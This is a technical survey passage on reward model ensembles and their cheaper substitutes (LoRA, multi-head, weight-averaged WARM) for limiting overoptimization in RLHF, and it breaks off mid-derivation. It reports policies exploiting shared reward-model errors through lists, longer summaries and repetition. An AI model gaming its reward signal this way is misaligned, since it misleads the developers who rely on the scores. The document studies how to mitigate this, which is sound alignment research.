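# Weight-averaged, LoRA and multi-head substitutes for reward model ensembles

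## Reward models, overoptimization and what each kind of ensemble costs

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number estimating how highly a person would rate the response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use a reward model to train another language model. The model in training writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each training step makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model only approximates human ratings, a language model trained hard against it drifts towards answers that the reward model overrates. Past some point the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimization.

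An ensemble is one of the usual defences. A developer trains several reward models, runs all of them on every response and combines the scores, so that one member's mistake counts for less. Five reward models take five times as much training, memory and scoring as one. Three other designs try to keep the benefit with less compute or memory. Weight averaging takes the mean of several reward models' parameters, which leaves one model to run. A LoRA ensemble keeps one set of base weights in memory and gives each member a small trainable add-on. A multi-head reward model shares the whole network except for a small output layer per member. In all three designs, the members either share most of their weights or have weights close enough for averaging to work, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. If they do, the ensemble adds little.

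### How a reward model learns its scores

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reward models with a scalar output from generative ones, which write a verdict as text, and implicit ones, whose reward is calculated from the trained model's own probabilities. The ensembles compared here consist of scalar models, which have a backbone and a head. The backbone, a stack of transformer layers usually copied from an existing language model, turns the text into a feature vector. The head, normally one linear layer, computes the reward as a weighted sum of the vector's entries. The head is much smaller than the backbone. In a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, the feature vector has 4,096 entries, so the head has about 4,096 weights.

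The training data are preference pairs: a prompt $x$, a response $y^+$ that a judge preferred, and a response $y^-$ that lost. The judge may be a paid labeller or another language model. Nobody supplies a numerical score. To get one out of the comparisons, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952, in which the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

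$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the pairs. If the model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores the winner 2 points below the loser, the loss is 2.13.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary and can vary between members. This doesn't affect a ranking of answers to one prompt by the members' mean score, because each member's offset shifts every answer equally. But under a rule like "use the lowest member's score", a member with a low zero point would always supply the score used. Recentring the scores fixes this. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made reward models comparable by shifting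 each one's scores so that the starting model's answers average zero.

The loss also treats every label as correct. A wrong label has the strongest effect on a model that already ranks the pair correctly. If the model scores the better response 2 points higher, the gradient has weight 0.12 when the label is right and 0.88 when it is wrong. Judges disagree often enough for this to matter. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced weight-averaged reward models, cites agreement of only 72.6% between the labellers of InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model.

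### Two ways to optimize against the score

The policy is the language model that the developer wants to improve. The simplest way to improve its output is best-of-n sampling, which requires no further training. The policy generates n responses, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n selects more strongly for high scores and gives responses further from what the policy would ordinarily generate.

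Researchers measure that distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: draw responses from the new policy, take the logarithm of the ratio between their probability under the new policy and under the old one, and average. For best-of-n the customary figure is

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

in units called nats. It comes to 1.2 for n = 8, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000, so each further nat needs nearly three times as many samples.

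This expression is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers treat it as exact. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most return the better output every time, so the true divergence stays below log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n gets, while the formula grows without limit. The approximation is good when n² times the probability of the most likely single response is far below 1. Long free-form answers tend to meet this condition but one-word answers do not, so a plot of ensemble results with this formula on its horizontal axis can overstate the divergence when answers are very short.

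Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights instead. The usual objective is the expected reward minus a penalty for leaving the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The exact solution multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$ and rescales. If the reward model overrates a response by one point, that response therefore gets $e^{1/\lambda}$ times the weight it should have, which is about 7 times at λ = 0.5 and about 22,000 times at λ = 0.1. Practical algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) only approach this solution, but they also push the model toward overrated responses.

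In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty did not prevent overoptimization by itself. A stronger penalty made training converge earlier, but at any given KL distance true quality was no better than without the penalty, so the effect resembled early stopping. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to hyperparameters.

### Measuring overoptimization with a gold reward model

Measuring overoptimization requires knowing the true quality of the answers, but human ratings are too expensive to collect at every step. Gao and colleagues instead used a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as the winner. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, holding back a tenth of the pairs for validation. They then optimized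 a policy against a proxy and tracked its gold score.

The gold score first rises and then falls. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

with separate constants α and β for each method. They chose the best-of-n form on data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, a true advance prediction, and it held. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a gold score of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Halving β would thus double both the distance a developer can safely go and the gain on arrival. Larger proxies had smaller β.

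Gao and colleagues offer an explanation based on two kinds of error. The first is independent noise added to the gold score. Selecting for a high proxy score then partly selects for noise, and if the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in the gold score. This noise makes optimization less efficient but never makes the gold score fall. They suggest that the gold score falls when the policy starts producing outputs unlike those in the training pairs. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it well past the point where it helps.

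Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL values are hard to compare across the two methods. The gold model, which stands in for human judgment, is itself a reward model, and its errors may correlate with the proxy's in a way that human judgments would not. The set-up also leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, rebuilt the experiment with current models, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and best-of-n up to 8,192. They varied the number of preference pairs from 600 to 300,000 and found that the peak gold reward follows the square root of the logarithm of that number. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fits almost as well ($R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact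 form is uncertain, but the reward grows slowly under either. Five hundred times as many pairs raise the square-root term only from 2.5 to 3.6, so collecting more labels helps but is an expensive way to protect against overoptimization.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, and shows that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4.

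### What a LoRA adapter is

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a way to fine-tune a large model without changing its original weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, replace a weight matrix $W$ by $W + BA$, where $W$ stays frozen and training adjusts only $B$ and $A$. If $W$ has d rows and d columns, $B$ is d by r and $A$ is r by d, with the rank r far smaller than d. A case with d = 3 and r = 1:

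$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0&-0.1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.1&0&-0.1\\0.2&1&-0.2\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The original matrix maps the input (1, 1, 0) to itself, and the adapted one maps it to (1.1, 1.2, 0). Training has six numbers to set instead of nine, which is no great saving, but the gap widens quickly. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million entries, and a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536, or 0.4%. Hu and colleagues start $B$ at zero, so that the adapted model is at first identical to the original. (They also multiply $BA$ by a constant divided by r, which the example sets to 1.)

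After training, one can add $BA$ to $W$ and store the sum, so the model runs as fast as the original, or keep the adapters separate and share $W$ between many of them. Hu and colleagues calculate that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, take 354 GB when they share $W$, compared with about 35 TB as separate models. A LoRA ensemble of reward models saves storage in the same way.

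### The bill for each design

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, give parameter counts for the full, LoRA and multi-head designs. Let k be the number of members, M the size of the backbone, L the size of a head and A the size of an adapter (a count here, not the matrix above). The figure for a weight average is that of a single ordinary reward model, because averaging produces one. The memory column is for five members, a 7-billion-parameter backbone and 2 bytes per parameter, and includes only the weights.

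| Design | Parameters held | Memory | Training | Forward passes per scored response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | k(M + L) | about 70 GB | k full runs | k |
| LoRA ensemble | M + kL + kA | about 15 GB | one full run, then k adapter runs | about k |
| Multi-head reward model | M + kL | just over 14 GB | one full run | 1 |
| Weight average | M + L | 14 GB | k full runs | 1 |

A backbone with 7 billion parameters takes 14 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, so five take 70 GB. The LoRA figure assumes that each adapter has 87.5 million parameters, 1.25% of the backbone, so five adapters add 0.9 GB. That size is fairly generous, since using rank 32 on every linear layer of a Llama-style 7B model takes about 80 million parameters. The five heads of a multi-head model add about 41 kilobytes.

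The three substitutes use almost the same amount of memory but differ in how much computation they need. An adapter in the first layer changes the input to every layer above it, so the five members of a LoRA ensemble have different activations from there on and can't share work. The response therefore has to go through the backbone about five times. A server can batch the five copies, which avoids reading the shared weights five times but doesn't reduce the arithmetic. Merging the adapters into the weights doesn't help either, since each merge produces another full-size model and five of them take 70 GB again. Putting adapters only in the upper layers would help: with 32 layers and adapters in the top 8, the members could share the first 24, and the total would fall to about two passes' worth of work. A multi-head model shares everything below the heads, so it returns five rewards from one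 pass.

In best-of-1,000 sampling, a five-member full or LoRA ensemble needs 5,000 passes per prompt, while a weight-averaged or multi-head model needs 1,000. The relative increase is smaller in reinforcement learning, because scoring is only part of the work. If the policy and reward models are the same size, writing a response, computing its probability under the starting policy and scoring it each take about as much arithmetic as one forward pass, and the weight update takes about as much as three. Going from one member to five then raises the total from about six passes to about ten, ignoring the extra value network that PPO trains.

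A weight average takes little compute to run, but it requires fully fine-tuning all five reward models separately first. Ramé and colleagues vary the hyperparameters between runs as in a grid search, so a team that would have run such a search anyway needs little extra training. The average also yields only one score per response, so there is no disagreement between members to use as a warning.

Zhang and colleagues found that a LoRA ensemble did poorly when its adapters were added to a backbone with no reward training. So they first fine-tune the whole backbone with several heads on part of the data, then train an adapter and a head for each member on the rest. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, also gives each member one adapter and one linear head. Adapter runs need much less memory than full fine-tuning, but training time falls far less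 than the number of trained parameters, because every example still passes through the whole backbone. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues measured 43.1 tokens per second per GPU with LoRA and 32.5 with full fine-tuning. If that ratio carried over to reward models, five adapter runs would take as long as 3.8 full runs on the same data.

Memory has limited the experiments so far. With three members on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, Zhang and colleagues could use the full ensemble for best-of-n but not for PPO, because training would have required loading all the reward models at once. Ramé and colleagues averaged the weights of up to ten reward models but ran the full ensemble with only two members, "for computational reasons". Neither paper therefore shows reward or win-rate curves from reinforcement learning with a full ensemble of more than two members, the comparison a developer choosing a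 substitute would most want to see.

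## What a full ensemble protects against and where it fails

Two papers from late 2023 tested five-member full ensembles in reinforcement learning, using reward models of 3 billion parameters or fewer. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles removed overoptimization almost completely. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that they reduced it but did not eliminate it. A design that needs fewer resources has to match these results. Both groups tried several ways of combining the five scores into one.

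### Rules for combining the scores

Write $R_i$ for the reward that member $i$ of $k$ gives a response. The simplest rule is the mean:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i$$

Averaging the members' scores reduces one member's error but doesn't remove it. If one of five members overrates a response by 5 points, the mean rises by 1, and a policy can gain that extra point by producing more similar responses.

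The minimum, which Coste and colleagues call worst-case optimization, is stricter:

$$R_{\text{min}} = \min_i R_i$$

As long as one member doesn't overrate a response, the combined score doesn't either. This way of combining scores needs no tuning, but it can mark down a good response that a single member underrates.

The third rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement. Coste and colleagues use the variance of the members' scores, with a weight λ that the developer chooses:

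$$R_{\text{pen}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(R_i - R_{\text{mean}}\right)^2$$

Eisenstein and colleagues subtract the standard deviation instead, and they also try the median.

Suppose three members score two responses to the same prompt, and member 1 overrates response B by 3 points.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance | Mean − standard deviation |
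|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.47 | 1.26 |
| B | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.59 |

B wins under the mean, and A wins under every other rule. If B were excellent and only member 1 had scored it correctly, the scores would be the same, and the conservative rules would discard the better response.

The variance penalty also depends on the units of the reward. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so λ = 0.5 can be a mild penalty for one ensemble and a severe one for another. A penalty on the standard deviation avoids this problem because the standard deviation also doubles.

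### Putting the members on one scale

The Bradley-Terry loss leaves the zero point of the reward arbitrary, so it can differ between ensemble members and from prompt to prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this makes the minimum and median of the members' rewards meaningless unless the members happen to have similar zero points.

In the example, suppose member 1's zero point on this prompt is 3 points lower. Its scores become −1.8 for A and 1.0 for B, and its training loss is unchanged. The mean still favours B by half a point. But the minimum is now −1.8 for A and 1.0 for B, and the variance-penalized scores are −0.83 and 1.0, so both conservative rules switch to B, the overrated response. All three members now give B exactly 1.0, so the developer no longer sees the disagreement that should have been a warning.

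The recentring that Gao and colleagues used shifts all of a model's scores by one number, so it removes only the average offset. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, standardize each model's scores by a mean and a spread that they estimate on separate calibration data. That also stops a member with widely spread scores from dominating the mean, but as they note, offsets on individual prompts can survive it. Eisenstein and colleagues deal with the problem during training by adding a term to the loss:

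$$\eta\;\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-))^2\big]$$

With η = 0.01, this gently pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero, so each member's zero point falls near the middle of the responses to that prompt. With existing reward models, a developer could score a few of the starting policy's answers to each prompt and subtract each member's average for those answers from its scores on that prompt. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) also centres rewards prompt by prompt, though it applies the minimum to rewards calculated from policies' own probabilities.

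As in best-of-n sampling, the mean needs none of this under group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This reinforcement learning algorithm samples several responses to a prompt and, in the formula that *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. The subtraction removes the constant that the members' offsets add to the mean. It doesn't remove their effect on the minimum, because the offsets have already affected which member supplies each score. A developer who wants to use the minimum with GRPO should first subtract each member's own group average from its scores.

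### Small reward models and wrong labels

Coste and colleagues rebuilt the gold-model experiment with open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold reward model had 7 billion, and they tried ensemble members with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion. The policy wrote two answers to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the better one. In a second version of the data, Coste and colleagues mislabelled 25% of the pairs, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

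The five members were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seed, which set the head's initial weights and the order of the examples. In the noisy version, they therefore all learned from the same wrong labels.

For best-of-n, Coste and colleagues tested values of n up to 12,500 with the 44-million-parameter ensemble members. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the single models' average with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. With clean labels, none of the three rules led to overoptimization. With noisy labels, the gold score rose and then fell under the mean, but didn't fall under the minimum or the variance penalty.

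A percentage gain in reward depends on where zero is set, so the win rates are easier to interpret. With noisy labels and the best of n = 12,500 answers selected, the gold model scored the ensemble's choice higher than a single model's on 58.3% of prompts for the minimum, 58.2% for the variance penalty and 57.8% for the mean. The differences between rules are smaller than the standard deviation across the five single models, which is about one point. So although the mean did overoptimize, it still did almost as well as the other rules at this n.

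PPO was a harder test for the ensembles. Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less. In a longer run of 10,000 steps with noisy labels and the small KL penalty, the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best.

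The choice of rule also mattered more in PPO. With noisy labels and 1.3-billion-parameter members, policies trained on the mean beat policies trained on a single model 56.2% of the time, and policies trained with the variance penalty beat them 63.1% of the time. With 7-million-parameter members, the figures were 50.8% and 59.0%, so the mean was hardly better than one model at that size. The standard deviations are between 3 and 4 points, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

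Disagreement between ensemble members helps explain the gap. During PPO with noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean and by about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean seems to have moved towards responses that only some members overrated.

Ensembles of four reward models did about as well as ensembles of five in most cases, and ensembles of three did noticeably worse. Picking the single model that did best on held-out data couldn't have replaced the ensemble, because the model with the highest validation loss of the five didn't overoptimize, while others with lower losses did.

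Some failures don't show up in the gold score. When asked for the airport nearest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model named the right one, placed it 10 miles from the centre, and then repeatedly called it a "major hub". The policy trained on the ensemble with a variance penalty repeated itself much less but put the airport 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. In this one example from a small policy, the ensemble reduced the repetition but did not fix the factual errors.

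### Reward models that agree until the policy changes

Eisenstein and colleagues asked where the differences between ensemble members come from. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each of these models five times per task, again changing only the seed, giving 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR) and helpful dialogue, which both used human preference data, and writing news summaries consistent with the article. A larger T5 reward model served as judge.

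The 25 models performed almost identically on held-out data. At 3 billion parameters on TL;DR, their mean accuracy was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed more under best-of-n sampling. An ordinary summary scored 0.67 on average. When one 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice at 2.88, while models from the same pretraining run scored it at 2.63 and models from other runs at 2.35. If the score from other runs is the fairer estimate, the model that made the choice overrated it by 0.53 points, and models from the same run overrated it by about half as much.

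An ensemble can only average out errors that its members don't share, so different pretraining seeds should help more than different fine-tuning seeds. The win rates support this. They are the percentage of prompts on which the chosen response beat one from the starting policy, using the mean rule with n = 64 for TL;DR and n = 32 for dialogue.

| Task and member size | One reward model | Five members, same pretraining run | Five members, different pretraining runs |
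|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

The fair comparison for the substitutes is with the ensembles whose members share a pretraining run. A LoRA ensemble or multi-head model has one pretrained backbone, and Eisenstein and colleagues note that the early work on LoRA ensembles and weight averaging considered only members that differ in fine-tuning. A substitute that matched the shared-pretraining ensembles would gain 1.4 to 2.6 points over one reward model in these tests. Such a gain is hard to detect with 500 prompts, because the standard error of a win rate near 80% is then 1.8 points.

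Reinforcement learning produced larger differences. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each strength of KL penalty; a weaker penalty lets the policy optimize harder. On TL;DR with 770-million-parameter reward models, reducing the penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the judge's score from 1.51 to 1.43 for a single reward model and from 1.66 to 1.56 for an ensemble from one pretraining run. For an ensemble from different pretraining runs, the score rose from 1.85 to 2.04. Weakening the penalty lowered the scores of all three designs with 220-million-parameter reward models and raised them with 3-billion-parameter ones. At the larger size and a penalty of 0.01, the two ensembles scored 2.36 and 2.37 when their members' rewards were averaged, against 1.73 for a single model.

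That tie at the largest size is encouraging for the substitutes, but it depends on which model judges the responses. The larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members and may share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also compared the responses using PaLM 2, a Google language model that hadn't been trained on these data. PaLM 2 also rated the ensembles' results above those of single models, but in its comparisons the win rate fell more often as the policy moved away from its starting point.

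The two papers disagree about conservative rules. In the best-of-n tests by Eisenstein and colleagues, the mean was usually at or near the top. On TL;DR, with 3-billion-parameter members from different pretraining runs, the mean won 90.0% of comparisons, the standard-deviation penalty 89.5%, the median 88.9% and the minimum 88.3%. But at 220 million parameters, the standard-deviation penalty won 73.1%, the minimum 72.7% and the mean 72.1%. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that variance between members may be a bigger problem in this setting. That would also fit the earlier results, because Coste and colleagues used small members and made a quarter of the labels wrong in the version where the mean did worst. Conservative rules are probably worth using when the members are individually unreliable, and matter less as the members improve.

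### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues found that about 8% of the responses in the dialogue data contained a list, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After reinforcement learning, the share rose to roughly 50% for policies trained against three of the five ensemble members, and for those trained against the full ensemble. On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length and in the amount of text they copied from the post, although people had only a small preference for slightly longer summaries. On the news task, the policies learned to write short summaries with few numbers, which are less likely to contradict the article. Ensembles helped little there, and using different pretraining seeds added almost nothing.

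No combining rule can correct an error that every member shares. If every member adds 2 points for a list, the mean and the minimum both rise by 2 and the variance doesn't change. Eisenstein and colleagues think that members disagree usefully about responses near the border between good and bad, but extrapolate in the same wrong direction once the policy has moved far from the training data. Afrin and Shihab prove that the members' scores alone can't reveal an error they all share, so finding one requires an outside measure of quality.

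The experiments by Coste and colleagues were less likely to expose such errors. Their gold model both supplied the labels and was used to judge the results, so any preference the ensemble members learned correctly from it, including a preference for long answers, counted as true quality. They also stopped most PPO runs after 3,000 steps, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues trained for up to 20,000. The more pessimistic result from Eisenstein and colleagues is therefore the better guide to training on human preferences.

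### Newer work on combining rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from one formula. They treat the reward of a response as uncertain, with each member's score as one equally likely value. An imaginary adversary may then shift probability towards the low scores, but pays β times the KL divergence between the shifted probabilities and the original ones. The lowest total that the adversary can reach becomes the reward for training:

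$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-R_i/\beta}\right)$$

When β is very large, shifting probability costs too much and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the lowest score and the formula gives the minimum. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution, the result is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). Real scores from a few members aren't normally distributed, and then the two versions can come apart. Here they are for the responses A and B from the first example:

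| β | Full formula, A | Full formula, B | Variance penalty, A | Variance penalty, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.49 | 1.81 | 1.49 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 1.47 | 1.38 | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.20 | −8.00 |

At β = 0.1, the variance penalty gives B a score of −8, although no member scored it below 1. Hahami and colleagues note this excess but still recommend the variance version as a default, because a handful of members is too few to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. Five members don't estimate the variance well either, since its relative error is about 71% even if the scores are normally distributed.

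Hahami and colleagues also recommend setting β equal to the strength of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, so that λ needs no tuning. With the penalty of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used, this gives λ = 50, a hundred times the 0.5 that worked best in their best-of-n tests. The full formula wouldn't solve this, because at β = 0.01 it is practically the minimum. Hahami and colleagues say the two coefficients can differ, and they report no experiments. Their formula makes clear what each rule assumes, but a developer still has to choose λ by testing.

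They also cite Eisenstein and colleagues for the view that the minimum can do worse than the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike, but the original results don't show that. Every ensemble had five members, so they didn't test the effect of size. At 3 billion parameters, the minimum trailed the mean by more when the members came from different pretraining runs (1.7 points on TL;DR and 2.4 on dialogue) than when they shared one (0.5 and 1.7).

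*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a single reward model, so it doesn't need to combine scores. Its method tests whether small changes to that model's parameters would move a response from above its group's average to below it, or the reverse.

Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would still help if developers kept retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this retraining, collecting new preferences on the latest policy's answers each time. They combined the reward models from successive rounds by taking the mean or minimum of their scores or by averaging their weights, and compared these with the newest model alone. Training each new reward model on the pooled preference data from all rounds greatly increased the gold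 score. A small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth round whichever options they chose.

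## Averaging the weights of several reward models

Weight averaging is meant to give the benefit of the mean rule with a single model, whose parameters are the mean of the members' parameters. Ramé and colleagues found that this works for reward models that share their pretraining. Their method, WARM, adapts "model soups", a technique for averaging fine-tuned image classifiers. There is no general reason to expect weight averaging to work, because a transformer's output depends very non-linearly on its weights, and the midpoint between two good networks can be useless.

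### The recipe

With k members, the steps are:

1. Take one pretrained language model and fine-tune it on good examples of the task. For a summarizing task, these were the summaries that had won their comparisons, and the run lasted 12,000 steps.
2. Add a head and train it alone, with the backbone frozen. This is called linear probing. Every member starts with a copy of this head.
3. Fine-tune k copies of the whole model on the same preference pairs. Each run sees the pairs in a different order and has its own learning rate (0.00001, 0.00004 or 0.0001) and dropout rate (5% or 10%, the share of activations that training switches off at random).
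4. Average the final weights of the k runs, giving each run equal weight:

$$\bar\phi = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\phi_i$$

Linear probing keeps the members close together. If the head started out random, the first training steps would change the backbone's features to suit arbitrary head weights, which would move the members further from their common starting point than necessary.

The runs can also start from different backbones. Ramé and colleagues saved checkpoints of the supervised run at 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 steps and started members from each, a variant they call Baklava. This makes the members more diverse without extra training, since the supervised run is needed anyway. They warn that a checkpoint from too early in the run gives a much less accurate reward model.

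They trained ten reward models, ranked them by accuracy on a test set and averaged the weights of the best two, the best six or all ten. Adding models from best to worst worked better than adding them in random order. The test set consisted of 92,000 pairs of summaries written by several language models, some of which had already been through RLHF, whereas the training summaries came from versions of GPT-3. A developer copying this step needs a similar set of labelled pairs from newer policies. The reported accuracies come from the same test set used for the ranking, so they slightly overstate how accurate the chosen models are.

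Averaging the weights takes little time or memory, because a script can add them up one model at a time. The script should keep the running sum in 32-bit precision, since rounding to 16 bits can erase the small changes that fine-tuning makes.

### Linear mode connectivity

Averaging can only work if the models that lie between two members are about as good as the members. This property is called linear mode connectivity. For two members with parameters $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, define the mixed model $\phi_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\phi_1 + \lambda\phi_2$, and let Acc be the share of test pairs in which a model scores the preferred response higher. Ramé and colleagues require that, for every λ between 0 and 1,

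$$\mathrm{Acc}(\phi_\lambda) \;\ge\; (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Acc}(\phi_1) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Acc}(\phi_2)$$

If the members reach 76% and 75%, the model halfway between them must reach at least 75.5%.

One way to test whether two reward models can be averaged is to build the mixed models for λ = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, measure their accuracy on held-out pairs, and plot the results against the straight line between the two ends. A dip below the line in the middle means that the members are too far apart to average. A third curve for the ensemble, which mixes the two members' scores in the same proportions, is also useful and needs no further model runs, because the scores at the two ends are already available.

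Ramé and colleagues ran this test on four pairs of models: two checkpoints from a single run, at 8,000 and 10,000 steps, and pairs from runs that differed only in data order, in learning rate, or in supervised checkpoint. The mixed models did at least as well as the straight line between the two original models' accuracies and stayed close to the ensemble's curve. The plotted accuracies all lie between roughly 75.8% and 76.5%, so the differences are small. With 92,000 preference pairs, the standard error is about 0.14 points, so a gain of half a point is probably real. A single larger reward model, which they used as a judge, reached 80.1% on the same preference pairs, so for ranking accuracy alone a bigger model helps far more than averaging.

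Averaging two checkpoints from a single run gained the least. This version of the method would take the least compute, since it needs one training run instead of k, but early checkpoints are less accurate and late ones are too similar to each other. The conference version of WARM lists this as a negative result.

Connectivity can fail even when two networks compute the same function. For example, a small reward model might have two hidden units. Unit 1 measures how factual a response is and has output weight +1, and unit 2 measures how repetitive it is and has output weight −1. A second model has the same units in the opposite order. Both models give a response with factuality 3 and repetition 1 a score of 2. In the averaged model, each unit outputs the average of the two features, which is 2 for this response. But both output weights are the average of +1 and −1, which is zero, so the model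 scores every response 0.

Networks trained from scratch have this kind of problem because nothing makes them store the same feature in the same place. According to earlier work that Ramé and colleagues cite, connectivity fails for such networks even if they start from the same random weights. Shared pretraining helps because it largely settles what each unit does before the runs separate, but it doesn't guarantee connectivity. Ramé and colleagues also cite a 2023 paper by Juneja and others that found limits to connectivity among fine-tuned models, and they keep the learning rates and dropout rates within a mild range to preserve it. The members need to differ enough to make different errors, but the more their weights differ, the closer they get to the point where averaging fails.

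The broken model in the example shows a flaw in the published accuracy formula. The formula counts ties as correct, so a model that scores everything 0 would get 100%. Counting each tie as half correct fixes this.

Even if every pair of members passes the test, the average of all of them may not be good, so a developer should also test the final model. Reward models that look alike on held-out data can disagree about responses picked by best-of-n, so pairs of responses written by an already optimized policy are a better test than more pairs from the original data.

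### Why the averaged model gives nearly the mean score

A Taylor expansion shows why the ensemble's curve and the weight average's curve stay close together. Ramé and colleagues mention this argument in one sentence, and the full derivation is short.

Fix one prompt and one response, and let $r(\phi)$ be the reward as a function of the parameters. Write each member as the average plus a deviation, $\phi_i = \bar\phi + \delta_i$. The deviations sum to zero by the definition of an average. Expanding around $\bar\phi$ gives

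$$r(\phi_i) = r(\bar\phi) + \nabla r(\bar\phi)^\top \delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^\top H \delta_i + \dots$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the reward at $\bar\phi$. Now take the mean over the members. The gradient is the same for all of them, so the first-order terms add up to the gradient times zero and disappear:

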